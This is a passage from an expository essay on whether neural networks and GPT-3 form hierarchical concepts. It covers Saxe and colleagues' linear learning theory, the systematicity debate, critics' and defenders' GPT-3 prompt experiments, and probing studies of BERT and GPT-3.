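Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, answered that question by simplifying the network until they could solve its equations. The journal PNAS published the work in 2019. Their network is linear, meaning that each unit just passes on the weighted sum of its inputs. If x is a list with a 1 for the current item and 0 for every other item, the hidden activity h and the predicted properties ŷ are

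h = W₁x

ŷ = W₂h

where W₁ and W₂ are the two tables of weights. Multiplying W₂ by W₁ gives a single table, so a shallow network with no hidden layer could learn to give exactly the same answers. The difference lies in how the two networks get there.

What the network has to learn is a table M, with a column for each item and a row for each property. A standard operation, singular value decomposition, splits any such table into a sum of simple parts called modes:

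M = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each mode combines a pattern v over the items with a pattern u over the properties. For example, v might be positive for animals and negative for plants, and u positive for "moves" and negative for "has roots". The mode's singular value, s, measures how much of the table the mode accounts for.

Saxe and colleagues assume that the weights start out small and random, that each training step changes them only a little, and that the inputs for different items are uncorrelated. Under those conditions the network learns each mode almost independently of the others. If a is the strength that a mode has reached in the network so far, then

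τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate and the number of examples. The strength a appears on the right because a correction to one layer has to pass through the weights of the other. While both layers have tiny weights for a mode, both learn it slowly. At that stage s − a is almost equal to s, so a grows roughly as a₀e^(2st/τ) from its starting value a₀. The singular value is in the exponent, which gives strong modes a large advantage. Each mode stays near zero for a while, rises quickly and levels off at s. It is halfway there at about

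t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀)

The learning time is inversely proportional to the singular value, apart from the logarithm, which changes little. For a shallow network the equation is τ db/dt = s − b, where b is the mode's strength, so every mode reaches half its final strength at about 0.69τ, whatever its singular value.

### Four living things

A table with four items is small enough to work through by hand. Saxe and colleagues used the same table, multiplied by a constant, in a simulation.

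| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The table contains no rows for "animal" or "plant". To find its singular values, count the properties that each pair of items has in common, which is what the product MᵀM does. Every item shares 3 properties with itself. The canary shares 2 with the salmon and 1 with each plant, and the oak and the rose likewise share 2:

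| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Salmon | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Oak | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Rose | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The item patterns v are the eigenvectors of this second table, the patterns that it only stretches or shrinks when it multiplies them. The stretching factor is the square of the singular value. Four patterns work:

- **Common to all**, (1, 1, 1, 1): the canary row gives 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7, and so does every other row, so s = √7.
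- **Animal versus plant**, (1, 1, −1, −1): the canary row gives 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3 and the oak row gives −3, so s = √3.
- **Canary versus salmon**, (1, −1, 0, 0): the canary row gives 3 − 2 = 1, the salmon row gives −1 and the plants give 0, so s = 1.
- **Oak versus rose**, (0, 0, 1, −1): by the same calculation, s = 1.

The modes match the levels of the small hierarchy, with the broadest at the top, although the table lists only items and properties. Putting the singular values into the formula, with the starting strength a₀ = 0.0001 that Saxe and colleagues used, gives the time at which each mode reaches half strength:

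| Mode | Singular value | Network with a hidden layer | Shallow network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common to all | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 1.92τ | 0.69τ |
| Animal versus plant | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 2.82τ | 0.69τ |
| Canary versus salmon | 1 | 4.61τ | 0.69τ |
| Oak versus rose | 1 | 4.61τ | 0.69τ |

The network with a hidden layer therefore learns what all four have in common, then the difference between animals and plants, and finally the two differences within the pairs, which it learns at the same time. Adding up the modes learned so far gives its predictions along the way:

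| Prediction | Common mode only | With animal versus plant | All modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary grows | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Canary moves | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Oak moves | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Canary flies | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Salmon flies | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |

At each stage the network predicts the average for the items it can't yet tell apart. One item in four flies, so at first every item gets 0.25. Once the network distinguishes animals from plants, both animals get 0.5, because one of the two flies. Its prediction for whether salmon fly therefore rises before falling to zero, peaking at about 0.43 instead of 0.5 because the stages overlap a little. Saxe and colleagues compare this with children's false belief that worms have bones, which they can't have learned by observing worms. They prove that a shallow network never makes such temporary mistakes.

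The result also holds for larger trees. Saxe and colleagues generated each property by tossing a coin at the top of the tree and passing the result down, with a small chance of reversing it on each branch. Items on nearby branches then share more properties, the singular values shrink with each level down, and the network learns the levels from the top down. The order can change with other data. If birds and fish were so different that their properties were negatively correlated, the network could learn to tell them apart before it learned to tell animals from plants. The same mathematics gives rings, grids and linear orders when the items' shared properties follow those patterns. The hierarchy comes from the data, and the network has no built-in preference for trees.

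A network can also find categories that are not obvious in the data. In one simulation, Saxe and colleagues scattered three categories through a table of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties that looked like random noise, and the network found all three. Its success depends on how many items and properties a category has, and how much more often those properties occur inside the category than outside it. At a moderate contrast (a signal-to-noise ratio of 1), the network can find a category of 40 items and 40 properties in a table of this size.

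### Typical members and new facts

The theory also explains typicality, which had been a problem for Quillian's network. An item's value in the pattern v is its position on the corresponding distinction. Compared with a penguin, a robin has more of the properties that separate birds from fish, so its position is more extreme and it produces a stronger response. In the four-item table, both members of each pair are equally typical.

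Suppose the network now learns one new fact, that canaries have some property X, and changes only the weights from the hidden layer to X. How far it extends X to another item depends on how similar the two hidden patterns are:

prediction for item j = (h_j · h_canary) / (h_canary · h_canary)

When the network has learned only the common mode, it extends property X fully, with a value of 1, to all the other items. Once it has also learned the animal–plant mode, the value for salmon is still 1, but the values for oak and rose drop to 0.21. After training is complete, the value is 0.37 for salmon and 0.14 for the plants. Studies have found that children's generalisations narrow in a similar way as they grow older.

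A network of this kind also meets the "use" reading, at least in this small world. Reversing the canary's position on the animal–plant distinction, without changing the rest of its pattern, changes "moves" from 1 to 0 and "has roots" from 0 to 1. "Grows" stays at 1, since plants grow too. Bark and petals each rise from 0 to 0.5, because the altered canary is a plant but neither an oak nor a rose.

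But the network makes sensible guesses about a new item from similarity among learned patterns, rather than by applying a strict rule of inheritance. For example, it might learn that a new creature, the blick, can move. Everything in the table that moves also grows, so a person would conclude that blicks certainly grow. By Saxe and colleagues' formula for new items, the fully trained network predicts "grows" with a strength of only 0.79, and "flies" and "swims" with 0.5 each.

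### Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection

In 1988, long before this theory, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that similarity of this kind was not enough. They were criticising connectionism, the view that the mind is a network of such units at the level psychologists study. They accepted that the states of these networks represent things, but argued that the networks lacked structure, meaning symbols that combine into larger expressions and processes that respond to how the parts fit together.

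Their main evidence is that thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. This is easy to explain if thoughts have parts, since both thoughts contain the same parts in different positions. But a network that can represent one may be unable to represent the other. The same applies to hierarchies. Quillian's rule works for any concept because it mentions no particular one, whereas Rumelhart's network handles "sparrow" only once training has placed it near the other birds.

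Hinton's network has one set of units for a person in the question and another for a person in the answer, so Colin has two unrelated representations. It can also complete a fact only from its first two terms. If it learns who Colin's aunts are, its design does not guarantee that it will name Colin when asked for the nephews of one of them. Hinton himself wrote that theories which treat a concept as a set of features explain little about structured reasoning, and he suggested that a network could translate between a concept's different representations.

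Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network could be built to manipulate structured symbols, but argued that the symbols would then explain the thinking and the network would merely be the hardware. *Systematicity redux* describes the resulting dilemma for connectionists: their theory is inadequate if their networks do not explain systematic thought, but it is not an alternative to the symbolic account if the networks explain such thought by processing symbols.

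Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists had never given up structure and had made many attempts to represent it in networks. One of the methods, due to Paul Smolensky, multiplies a vector for each concept by a vector for its role and adds up the results:

"John loves the girl" = John ⊗ lover + girl ⊗ loved

Swapping the two concepts gives a different sum, and multiplying the sum by the vector for "lover" recovers John if the role vectors are at right angles. This works for any concept vector, including one for an invented word, so it has the generality Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded. The two could still say that Smolensky had built a symbol system out of vectors. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists this model and several others, including Pollack's and Chalmers's, and concludes that it was generally unclear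 whether they met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Networks such as Jeffrey Elman's, which learned from sentences instead of following a hand-designed scheme, were somewhat systematic but considerably less so than people are.

The objection is strong against the general-rule reading of the claim about GPT-3 but weak against the other three. Even a four-item network has groupings and levels, and its predictions depend on them. The lack of a built-in guarantee also doesn't show that a large network cannot learn to behave systematically.

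### From property tables to text

The learning theory describes a linear network that receives a complete and correct list of properties for every item. Language models are trained very differently. GPT-3 received sentences, and people seldom write that canaries grow or have skin, because everyone knows it. It was also trained to predict the next token, which is usually not a property of anything.

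Linearity is just as severe a restriction, because a linear network responds to "canary" in the same way every time, whereas GPT-3's activation for a word depends on the words before it. Saxe and colleagues write that the phenomena their network can capture "barely scratch the surface of semantic cognition". They list several it cannot capture, including computation that depends on context and the binding of items to roles, an ability that Fodor and Pylyshyn considered essential. But the order of learning in the linear theory closely matches the order Rogers and McClelland had found in a nonlinear network, so that part of the result does not seem to depend on linearity.

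Correct answers do not guarantee a hierarchy inside the network. Saxe and colleagues compared networks that started from small random weights with networks that started from large ones, and all of them learned the same answers. The similarities among hidden patterns were nearly identical across the networks that started with small weights, but differed across those that started with large ones.

Text may still supply something like the table's listed properties through counts of which words appear together. Words for animals, for example, occur near each other and near "fly", "swim" and "feed". *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces the hierarchy in language models to such counts.

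## The dispute over whether GPT-3 was a larger ELIZA, 2020 to 2023

Outsiders could see only GPT-3's answers, so most arguments about it were based on them. None of the best-known critics appears to have written that GPT-3 has "no hierarchical concepts". Several came close, but their claims differ a good deal in strength.

### What the critics wrote

In August 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published the first prominent attack, *GPT-3, Bloviator*. OpenAI had not given them access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran a small number of prompts for them. *GPT-3, Bloviator* printed six of the continuations. In one prompt, a thirsty person with a bad cold accidentally pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer finds his suit trousers stained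 but owns a clean and expensive bathing suit, and in GPT-3's continuation he wears it to court. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 learns only correlations between words. They wrote that it does not infer the is-a relation that grape juice is a drink, though it can find word correlations consistent with that.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote in *The Economist* in June 2022 that "there are no concepts behind the GPT-3 scenes", only a huge amount of absorbed text. His article, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, printed nine exchanges in which he and his colleague David Bender had asked GPT-3 absurd questions. GPT-3 replied that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast, and that the Golden Gate Bridge crossed Egypt for the second time in October 2016. Hofstadter accepted that a network that could also see,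 hear and act might one day form flexible concepts.

The closest published wording to the claim is milder. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, write that human understanding arises from "coherent, hierarchical sets of relations among concepts", including knowledge of causes. They use "hierarchical" to cover more than is-a relations. In their view, language models lack the conceptual understanding needed to use language robustly in the real world, though the largest show "limited sparks" of the abilities involved. They mainly survey a divided field, citing a 2022 poll that asked 480 language researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense; 51 per cent said yes and 49 per cent said no.

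Also in 2022, a researcher named Veres posted *My argument against AGI* on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argues that neural networks write correct Python without using the formal grammar that defines it, so success at a task reveals nothing about the competence that people need for it. In his view, networks can mimic a symbolic system when they have plenty of examples, but they struggle with planning, where they have few. When readers pressed him, he accepted that an artificial network can in principle carry out symbolic computations, but he denied that current ones learn rules defined over symbols. His position is close to Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection of 1988.

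Read literally, Hofstadter's sentence implies that GPT-3 does not even group similar things. Marcus and Davis accept that it does something like grouping, because a grouping test measures the kind of correlation that fits "grape juice is a drink", but they deny that GPT-3 draws conclusions from that correlation. Veres's argument applies only to the general rule.

### The ELIZA effect

The ELIZA effect is the human tendency to attribute understanding to a machine that shows even a hint of humanlike language. It takes its name from Weizenbaum's program, which convinced some users that it understood them. Mitchell and Krakauer report that sceptics consider anyone who credits language models with understanding to be a victim of it. The sceptics' case is strongest when one joins this effect to the evidence from errors:

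1. ELIZA's fluent replies convinced people that it understood them, although DOCTOR contained only a few flat lists of words. Fluent text is therefore not evidence of concepts.
2. GPT-3 also produces its text from patterns among words.
3. GPT-3 makes errors that a system with concepts would not make.
4. GPT-3 therefore probably has no concepts either, only a far larger stock of patterns.

The warning about fluency is sound, and it also applies to test scores. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which a model reads an argument and chooses which of two statements is consistent with it. BERT scored nearly as well as people. Other researchers then found that words such as "not" predicted many of the correct answers, and when they removed those cues, BERT did little better than chance. This removes one reason to believe that a model has concepts, without giving a reason to believe that it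 lacks them.

The comparison of word patterns is weaker, because "pattern" means something very different for each system. In ELIZA, it is a template that a person wrote to match particular words, while in GPT-3 it is any regularity in 300 billion tokens that the weights encode, which can include a hierarchy. The four-item network of Saxe and colleagues learned only which properties go with which items, yet its strongest modes matched the levels of a small tree. Learning correlations is therefore compatible with having concepts. Marcus and Davis's remark about grape juice has the same problem. If GPT-3 has the correlations that fit "grape juice is a drink", it is unclear what an inference would add to them, and Marcus and Davis offer no test that could distinguish the two.

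In the summer of 2020, the philosopher David Chalmers contributed to Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues' *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*. He described GPT-3's training as mindless but argued that predicting text really well requires some capacities of general intelligence. He left open whether GPT-3 understands its words, because it never connects them to perception or action.

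### ELIZA and GPT-3 on similar inputs

If GPT-3 were just a larger ELIZA, it should handle categories much as ELIZA does. ELIZA's replies follow from its script. For GPT-3, only published replies count as evidence, and these seldom match the input exactly.

| Input | ELIZA with DOCTOR | Closest documented behaviour of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| My husband takes care of me | "Your husband takes care of you" | Named both of Barack Obama's parents, but did not know the answer to a long kinship question ending in "husband" |
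| A dax is a bird | "Please go on", or a stored remark | Wrote a sentence about playing an invented musical instrument |
| How many kidneys does a cow have? | "Why do you ask?" | "Two" |
| How many kidneys does a pencil have? | Another reply from the same list | Called the question nonsense, as its prompt allowed |

ELIZA has no FAMILY tag for "husband", so it just returns the sentence with the pronouns swapped. GPT-3's answers about relatives show more knowledge of families than ELIZA has, but they do not show whether it counts a husband as family. The long question, which has six links, asked for the husband of the oldest daughter of the mother of Queen Elizabeth's great-grandfather in the male line. GPT-3 replied that it did not know, which the prompt had listed as a possible answer.

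ELIZA keeps nothing from the sentence about the dax, and it would keep nothing from "An owl is a bird" either. Brown and colleagues also gave GPT-3 an invented word, after showing it an example of the task. Told that a "Gigamuru" is a type of Japanese musical instrument, GPT-3 wrote a sentence whose speaker had received one as a gift and loved to play it at home. The definition did not mention playing, so GPT-3 had applied something about musical instruments to the new word. ELIZA cannot do this, but "instrument" and "play" occur together so often that simple word association might explain the result.

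The kidney questions come from *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. A person who had never read about cows' kidneys could work out the answer in two steps, since a cow is a mammal and mammals are vertebrates. ELIZA responds only to the keyword "how", whatever noun follows. GPT-3 gave different answers for the cow and the pencil, and it also said that a chicken has two eyes and a spider has eight. It may have recalled each of these as a separate fact, so the replies don't prove that it made a two-step inference. They do show that GPT-3's output, unlike ELIZA's, depends on what kind of thing the noun names.

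GPT-3 could also behave very much like ELIZA. In an early informal test, Kevin Lacker asked it how to sporgle a morgle, and it replied that one does so "by using a sporgle", which mostly repeats the question. But Chalmers reports that GPT-3 did a reasonable job on a kind of letter puzzle that came out of Hofstadter's own laboratory. This was the finding of Melanie Mitchell, who had spent years writing a program for such puzzles, though her program was still better. In one puzzle, abc changes to abd, and the solver must say what iijjkk changes to. GPT-3 could give iijjll, an answer that can be reached by reasoning only if each pair of letters is treated as a single unit.

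### The argument from errors

Only some of the critics' examples are relevant to whether GPT-3 organises concepts in hierarchies. Marcus and Davis's prompt about two friends buying a present tests whether GPT-3 can keep track of who already owns what, and their prompt about clothes left at the dry cleaner's tests whether it can keep track of a location. A system with a perfect hierarchy of concepts could fail both. It could also make the mistake in an example from a critic named Smith, quoted in *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), in which GPT-3 wrote that it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes.

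The fried eggs, grape juice and bathing suit examples are more relevant to whether GPT-3 organises knowledge in hierarchical concepts. Only animals eat, so a system that classed fried eggs as food should not describe them as eating breakfast. The bathing suit example looks like a mistake about words, as if anything called a suit could be worn as a formal suit.

Each of these responses has another explanation, and Marcus and Davis themselves quote a version of it from Summers-Stay, who compared GPT-3 to an improvising actor who never breaks character and fakes whatever he does not know. Amanda Askell of OpenAI made a similar observation in Zimmermann and colleagues. GPT-3 praises science if the prompt introduces the speaker as Sarah, who likes science, and disparages it if the speaker is Bob, who thinks science is nonsense. A question about what fried eggs eat presupposes that they eat something,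 and a program that continues text may continue from that premise, as a novelist would, whether or not it groups eggs with food. In the lawyer's story, the prompt emphasises how stylish the bathing suit is, and a reader of fiction would expect such a detail to matter.

Even GPT-3's foolish answers are usually the right kind of answer. In them, the eggs eat toast and fruit, which are breakfast foods, and the bridge crosses Egypt in a particular month and year. Word association could also produce these answers, but they don't fit Hofstadter's description of random babbling.

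People also make errors of this kind. Scott Alexander (2022), in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 per cent right against 63 per cent for GPT-3. One child is too small a sample to generalise from, but nobody would infer from her score that she lacked concepts. Alexander also retells interviews that the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria held with Uzbek peasants. One agreed that "animal" fits both a chicken and a dog. When asked about a fish and a crow, a peasant refused to use the word for either, because a crow can eat a fish but a fish can't eat a crow. Treating a wrong answer about categories as proof that the speaker has none would mean concluding that this peasant had none.

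Marcus replied in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift* that such comparisons matter only if the aim is to copy people, faults included. He argued that a machine should do better where people are weak, just as nobody would praise a computer for bad arithmetic. This is a fair answer about what to build, but the peasant and the child still show that someone can make errors and have concepts.

### The replies to Hofstadter's questions

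Marcus and Davis had foreseen that defenders would reword the prompts. They reworded the grape juice prompt themselves, asking GPT-3 to choose between "a dangerous mixture" and "a safe mixture", and it chose the safe one. A random guess between two options would be right half the time, but Marcus and Davis objected instead that nobody can tell in advance which wording will work.

Nick Cammarata of OpenAI had meanwhile found a way to get GPT-3 to reject nonsense questions. His prompt introduced a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, and it included two examples. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* extended the prompt and tested it on 51 questions. GPT-3 sorted 14 of 15 nonsense questions and 29 of 36 sensible ones correctly. Five of the seven errors on sensible questions involved things nobody could know, such as what Cleopatra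 ate on the day she met Caesar. These figures slightly overstate GPT-3's accuracy, because they include a question about hard drives that it got right only after the experimenter added examples to the prompt.

Two details of the experiment support the critics. GPT-3 missed only one nonsense question, which was about the volume of a square. The category errors it caught, such as the weight of red or the kidneys of a pencil, combine words from unrelated subjects, whereas "volume" and "square" belong to the same subject. One would expect this if GPT-3 were detecting odd combinations of words. The experimenter also rewrote the nonsense examples from the prompt as sensible questions, and GPT-3 called six of the eight nonsense. It rejected "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?", apparently because an earlier nonsense question had mentioned rainbows and Hawaii.

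After Hofstadter's article, a LessWrong user called rictic applied the same idea to Hofstadter and Bender's questions. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* reports a single attempt with text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 with further training. A coin toss decided whether each question would be real or absurd, and rictic says the model told them apart reliably. rictic also points out that one of Hofstadter's examples is not strictly absurd, because a Sudanese refugee nearly walked across the English Channel through the tunnel in 2015.

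Other people got worse results with the same prompt. One commenter found that the model dismissed two questions as nonsense, one about Warren Harding's great-grandparents and one about the size of the writer Lysander Spooner's childhood home. A second commenter reran the list with a setting that generates twenty answers and keeps the most probable. This time the model answered that there was no record of the size of Spooner's house, but it rejected a sensible question about fitting ten elephants into a Tesla.

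Davis suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. To test this, Davis (2022) allowed a third reply, "I don't know", and published every question he asked with that prompt. GPT-3 still called at least three meaningful questions nonsense, and it said "I don't know" to several easy ones, including whether someone could put a tomato on top of their driving licence. Of the questions it did answer, it got five right and two wrong. It did distinguish between two questions about the prophet Amos, replying "I don't know" when asked his mother's name and calling the question about his pet lobster's name nonsense. Davis judged that GPT-3 did better than chance on a very small sample but was not reliable.

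The best defence of Hofstadter came from a commenter who asked how much evidence GPT-3 needs before it can call a question nonsense. By Bayes' rule,

odds after reading the question = odds before × strength of the evidence

Absurd questions are rare in ordinary text, perhaps one in 10,000 by the commenter's rough guess. At that rate, a reader needs evidence that multiplies the odds by about 40,000, from 1 to 9,999 up to 4 to 1, to become 80 per cent sure that a question is absurd. If a prompt announces that some questions will be nonsense, the starting probability might be one in three, and the evidence only has to multiply the odds by 8. A crude cue could be enough for that, such as "Obama" and "prime number" appearing in one sentence. Someone who knows what bridges and countries are can spot the absurdity without a warning, so success with the warning is much less impressive than success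 without it.

This argument limits what the replies show, but it does not restore Hofstadter's conclusion that GPT-3 had no sense that its babbling was babbling. When given a short prompt, GPT-3 usually flagged nonsense questions, so the model contained information that separates most of them from sensible ones. This is evidence that it grouped questions by whether they made sense, but not much evidence about whether it organised concepts in a hierarchy.

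### Pronouns and green cheese

Veres's posts led to a more careful exchange. He had claimed that no language model could reliably work out what "it" refers to in "The dog chased the cat but it got away" and "The dog chased the cat but it tripped and fell". A reader told davinci, the full-size GPT-3, that it was an expert in English comprehension, ran each sentence five times, and reported that all ten answers were correct. Because the trials used only two sentences, a model with an arbitrary fixed preference for each would get all ten right one time in four, compared with about one time in 1,000 for ten independent guesses.

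In a harder case, Veres asked GPT-3 whether a certain "if … then" sentence is true. The condition was that the moon is made of green cheese and that cows chew cud, and the conclusion simply repeated the part about the moon. The correct answer is yes, because any sentence of the form "if A and B, then A" is true whatever A and B are. GPT-3 answered no, and Veres suggested that it had evaluated only whether the moon is made of cheese.

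The reader then put a worked example in the prompt. GPT-3 accepted the pattern for "grass is blue" and for "blurbles can fnurble", whose important words were all invented. It still rejected the sentence about the moon, even in a version without the cows, where the condition and the conclusion are the same. Without a worked example, it got the blurbles wrong too. When the reader asked for a step-by-step explanation, it was right about the moon a little less than half the time. He concluded that GPT-3 was guessing about the logic, although it had seemed to understand the dog and the cat.

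The blurble case suggests that GPT-3 could apply the form of the rule to new words, at least after seeing an example. The moon case shows that a familiar falsehood could override the rule. One of Luria's peasants did something similar. Told that all bears are white where there is always snow, and that Novaya Zemlya always has snow, he declined to name the colour of the bears there because he had only ever seen black ones. A general rule of inheritance has to work whatever the content, so failures like GPT-3's count against the strongest reading of "has hierarchical concepts". They are only indirect evidence, because the rule in these cases is a logical one that involves no categories.

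### What a failure can show

*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* says that one can prove that GPT-3 knows how to do something but not that it doesn't, because a slightly different prompt may get a much better result. It is right that failure doesn't prove ignorance, but too generous about success, which may rest on a cue such as an odd pair of words. An answer depends on what the weights encode, but also on how the model has interpreted the task, whose voice it is continuing and which token the program happens to draw, so a wrong answer alone doesn't show which of these caused the error.

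Suppose one system has the category it needs but uses it so unevenly that it fails 40 per cent of yes-or-no questions, while another lacks the category and fails 50 per cent by guessing. A single failure is only 1.25 times as likely from the second system as from the first, but ten failures in a row on separate questions are about 9 times as likely. Repeated failure under many wordings is therefore real evidence that a system lacks the category, and defenders who blame every failure on the prompt make their own view impossible to test. But the critics published only a handful of failures, chosen because they were striking, and often from one wording each.

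The same failures are much stronger evidence that GPT-3 is unreliable. If its answer about grape juice changes with the wording, it does not consistently use what it has encoded about drinks, and that is a problem for anyone who depends on its answers, whatever it has encoded. This was a large part of what Marcus and Davis wanted to establish. In June 2022 Marcus described the failures as "evidence (not proof)" that researchers should look for alternatives to ever larger models. He put the chance that AI would need a change of paradigm at 90 per cent and the chance that it would need explicit manipulation of symbols at 80 per cent, while Alexander put them at 60 and 34 per cent.

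### What the critics said later

Hofstadter publicly changed his mind within about a year. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning and AI* transcribes an interview, posted in June 2023, in which he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had never imagined that deep thinking could come out of a network whose signals travel in only one direction. His doubts began before his article. Melanie Mitchell records that in 2014 he told a group of Google engineers that AI's progress terrified him.

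Hofstadter also discussed concepts with David Brooks, whose July 2023 *New York Times* column is quoted in the discussion of *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind*. For Hofstadter, intelligence means finding the essence of a situation, mostly by analogy. For example, someone who hears a snubbed author claim that he never wanted readers anyway can place the remark in the category "sour grapes". Hofstadter told Brooks that AI could not reliably do this two years earlier, but that systems such as ChatGPT now did it all the time, and he asked how anyone could then say that they lacked understanding. He did not say that he had been wrong about the GPT-3 of 2022, and his dates suggest that he still thought the older systems had lacked this ability.

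Mitchell did not adopt his view. According to a summary in the same discussion, she later wrote in *Science* that the models' successes came from contaminated data, poor benchmarks and shallow shortcuts.

Hofstadter's change of view also had limits. Mind Matters' *Computer scientist responds to claims that chatbots are conscious* reports that he later replied to a reader who was sure that a chatbot had shown signs of consciousness. Hofstadter rejected the idea and warned of the ELIZA effect's power over intelligent people, and Marcus published the reply in his newsletter. Hofstadter was writing about consciousness, so he was not withdrawing what he had told Brooks about categories.

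## What models' answers show about categories and inheritance, 2020 to 2026

Nobody knew how well a program without concepts would have done on the prompts that critics and defenders of GPT-3 exchanged. A controlled test uses many questions chosen in advance and compares the model's score with chance or with the score of a simpler program. Researchers ran early tests of this kind on BERT.

### Robins, negation and plurals

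In *What BERT is not* (2019), Allyson Ettinger gave two sizes of BERT the beginnings of simple sentences, such as "A robin is a", and compared the probabilities of a true category and a false one as the next word. Her 72 items used 18 nouns and nine categories from a 1983 psychology experiment. Both models assigned a higher probability to the true category in every affirmative sentence. In every negated sentence, such as "A robin is not a", they assigned a higher probability to the word that made the sentence false. The larger model's most likely words after "A robin is not a" were "robin" and "bird".

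The results on negated sentences are not direct evidence against a hierarchy, because a system could have an excellent one and still ignore the word "not". They do make the perfect score less impressive, because BERT would predict "bird" in both kinds of sentence if it were simply predicting words that go with "robin". BERT did show some sensitivity to negation. With sentences that people might actually say, for example about how hard it is to give up smoking, the larger model gave the true ending a higher probability 87.5 per cent of the time, against 37.5 per cent for less natural sentences, though there were only 16 items of this sort.

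Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020), in *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, tested whether the affirmative result held when the wording changed slightly. They extended the list to 576 nouns and asked about each in the singular ("A robin is a") and in the plural ("Robins are"). BERT chose among the same nine categories each time. For comparison, they used word2vec, a 2013 method that learns one fixed vector for each word from the words around it. Word2vec does not process sentences, so its answer was the category whose vector was closest to the noun's.

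| Method | Singular correct | Plural correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common category | 22.9% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| word2vec | 60.6% | 54.7% | 43.8% |
| BERT | 67.5% | 44.1% | 36.6% |

BERT completed "A car is a" with "vehicle" but "Cars are" with "trees". It got both the singular and the plural right for 36.6 per cent of the nouns, only slightly more than the roughly 30 per cent expected if success on one were unrelated to success on the other. Word2vec did better on this paired test, even though it cannot represent which of two words is more general.

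Ravichander and colleagues also searched Wikipedia, which was part of BERT's training text, for sentences of the form "an X is a Y". BERT was right on 78 per cent of the pairs found in such sentences, and they suspected that it was mostly retrieving statements from its training text. Hanna and Mareček (2021) found that, with better prompts, BERT could name the hypernym with up to 57 per cent accuracy on a test limited to hypernyms that prompting could in principle produce. It did worse on uncommon words.

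These scores are weak evidence about GPT-3, because BERT is so different from it. But they do show that a model's correct answer that a robin is a bird is little proof of a hierarchy of concepts, since word2vec, which has no is-a links, does nearly as well.

### Three ways to map GPT-3's concepts

Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) published the most thorough comparison between people and GPT-3, *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*. They tested whether different tasks reveal the same similarities among concepts, but did not test is-a relations. They used 30 concepts: 15 tools, such as hammer and anvil, and 15 reptiles or amphibians, such as cobra and toad.

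The first method compares concepts by their features. In an earlier Belgian study, people listed features of many words in Dutch, and four raters then judged which features applied to which concept. For GPT-3, the researchers asked the model five times for the features of each concept and collected 580 different features. They then asked it a yes-or-no question about every combination of concept and feature, such as whether alligators are ectothermic. GPT-3 answered yes to 7,845 of the 17,400 questions. The researchers recorded the answers for each concept as a row of ones and zeros and treated concepts with similar rows as similar.

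The second method uses triplets, in which a person or GPT-3 chooses which of two words is closer in meaning to a third. For example, GPT-3 chose "spanner" over "alligator" as closer to "shovel". Eighteen American volunteers made 3,600 such choices, and GPT-3 received the same triplets. A program then placed the 30 concepts in a three-dimensional space so that the distances predicted the choices as well as possible.

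In the third method, ten other Americans rated the similarity of all 435 possible pairs on a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-3 rated the same pairs.

Each method yields a map of the 30 concepts. Suresh and colleagues compared pairs of maps using Procrustes analysis, which shifts, rotates and resizes one map to fit the other as closely as possible. The square of the resulting correlation can be read as the share of the variation in one map's distances that the other reproduces, with 1 indicating a perfect fit. They report that the map based on GPT-3's ratings reproduced less than half of the variation in the model's other two maps.

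| Methods compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features and triplets | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Features and ratings | 0.84 | below 0.5 |
| Triplets and ratings | 0.72 | below 0.5 |

People's maps agreed even though the methods also differed in language and country. GPT-3's three maps agreed less well, although they came from a single model, which Suresh and colleagues describe as the DaVinci variant. Their sample answers are labelled davinci-002 and davinci-003, which suggests that the researchers used versions with further training rather than the original davinci of 2020.

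### Missing structure or uneven access

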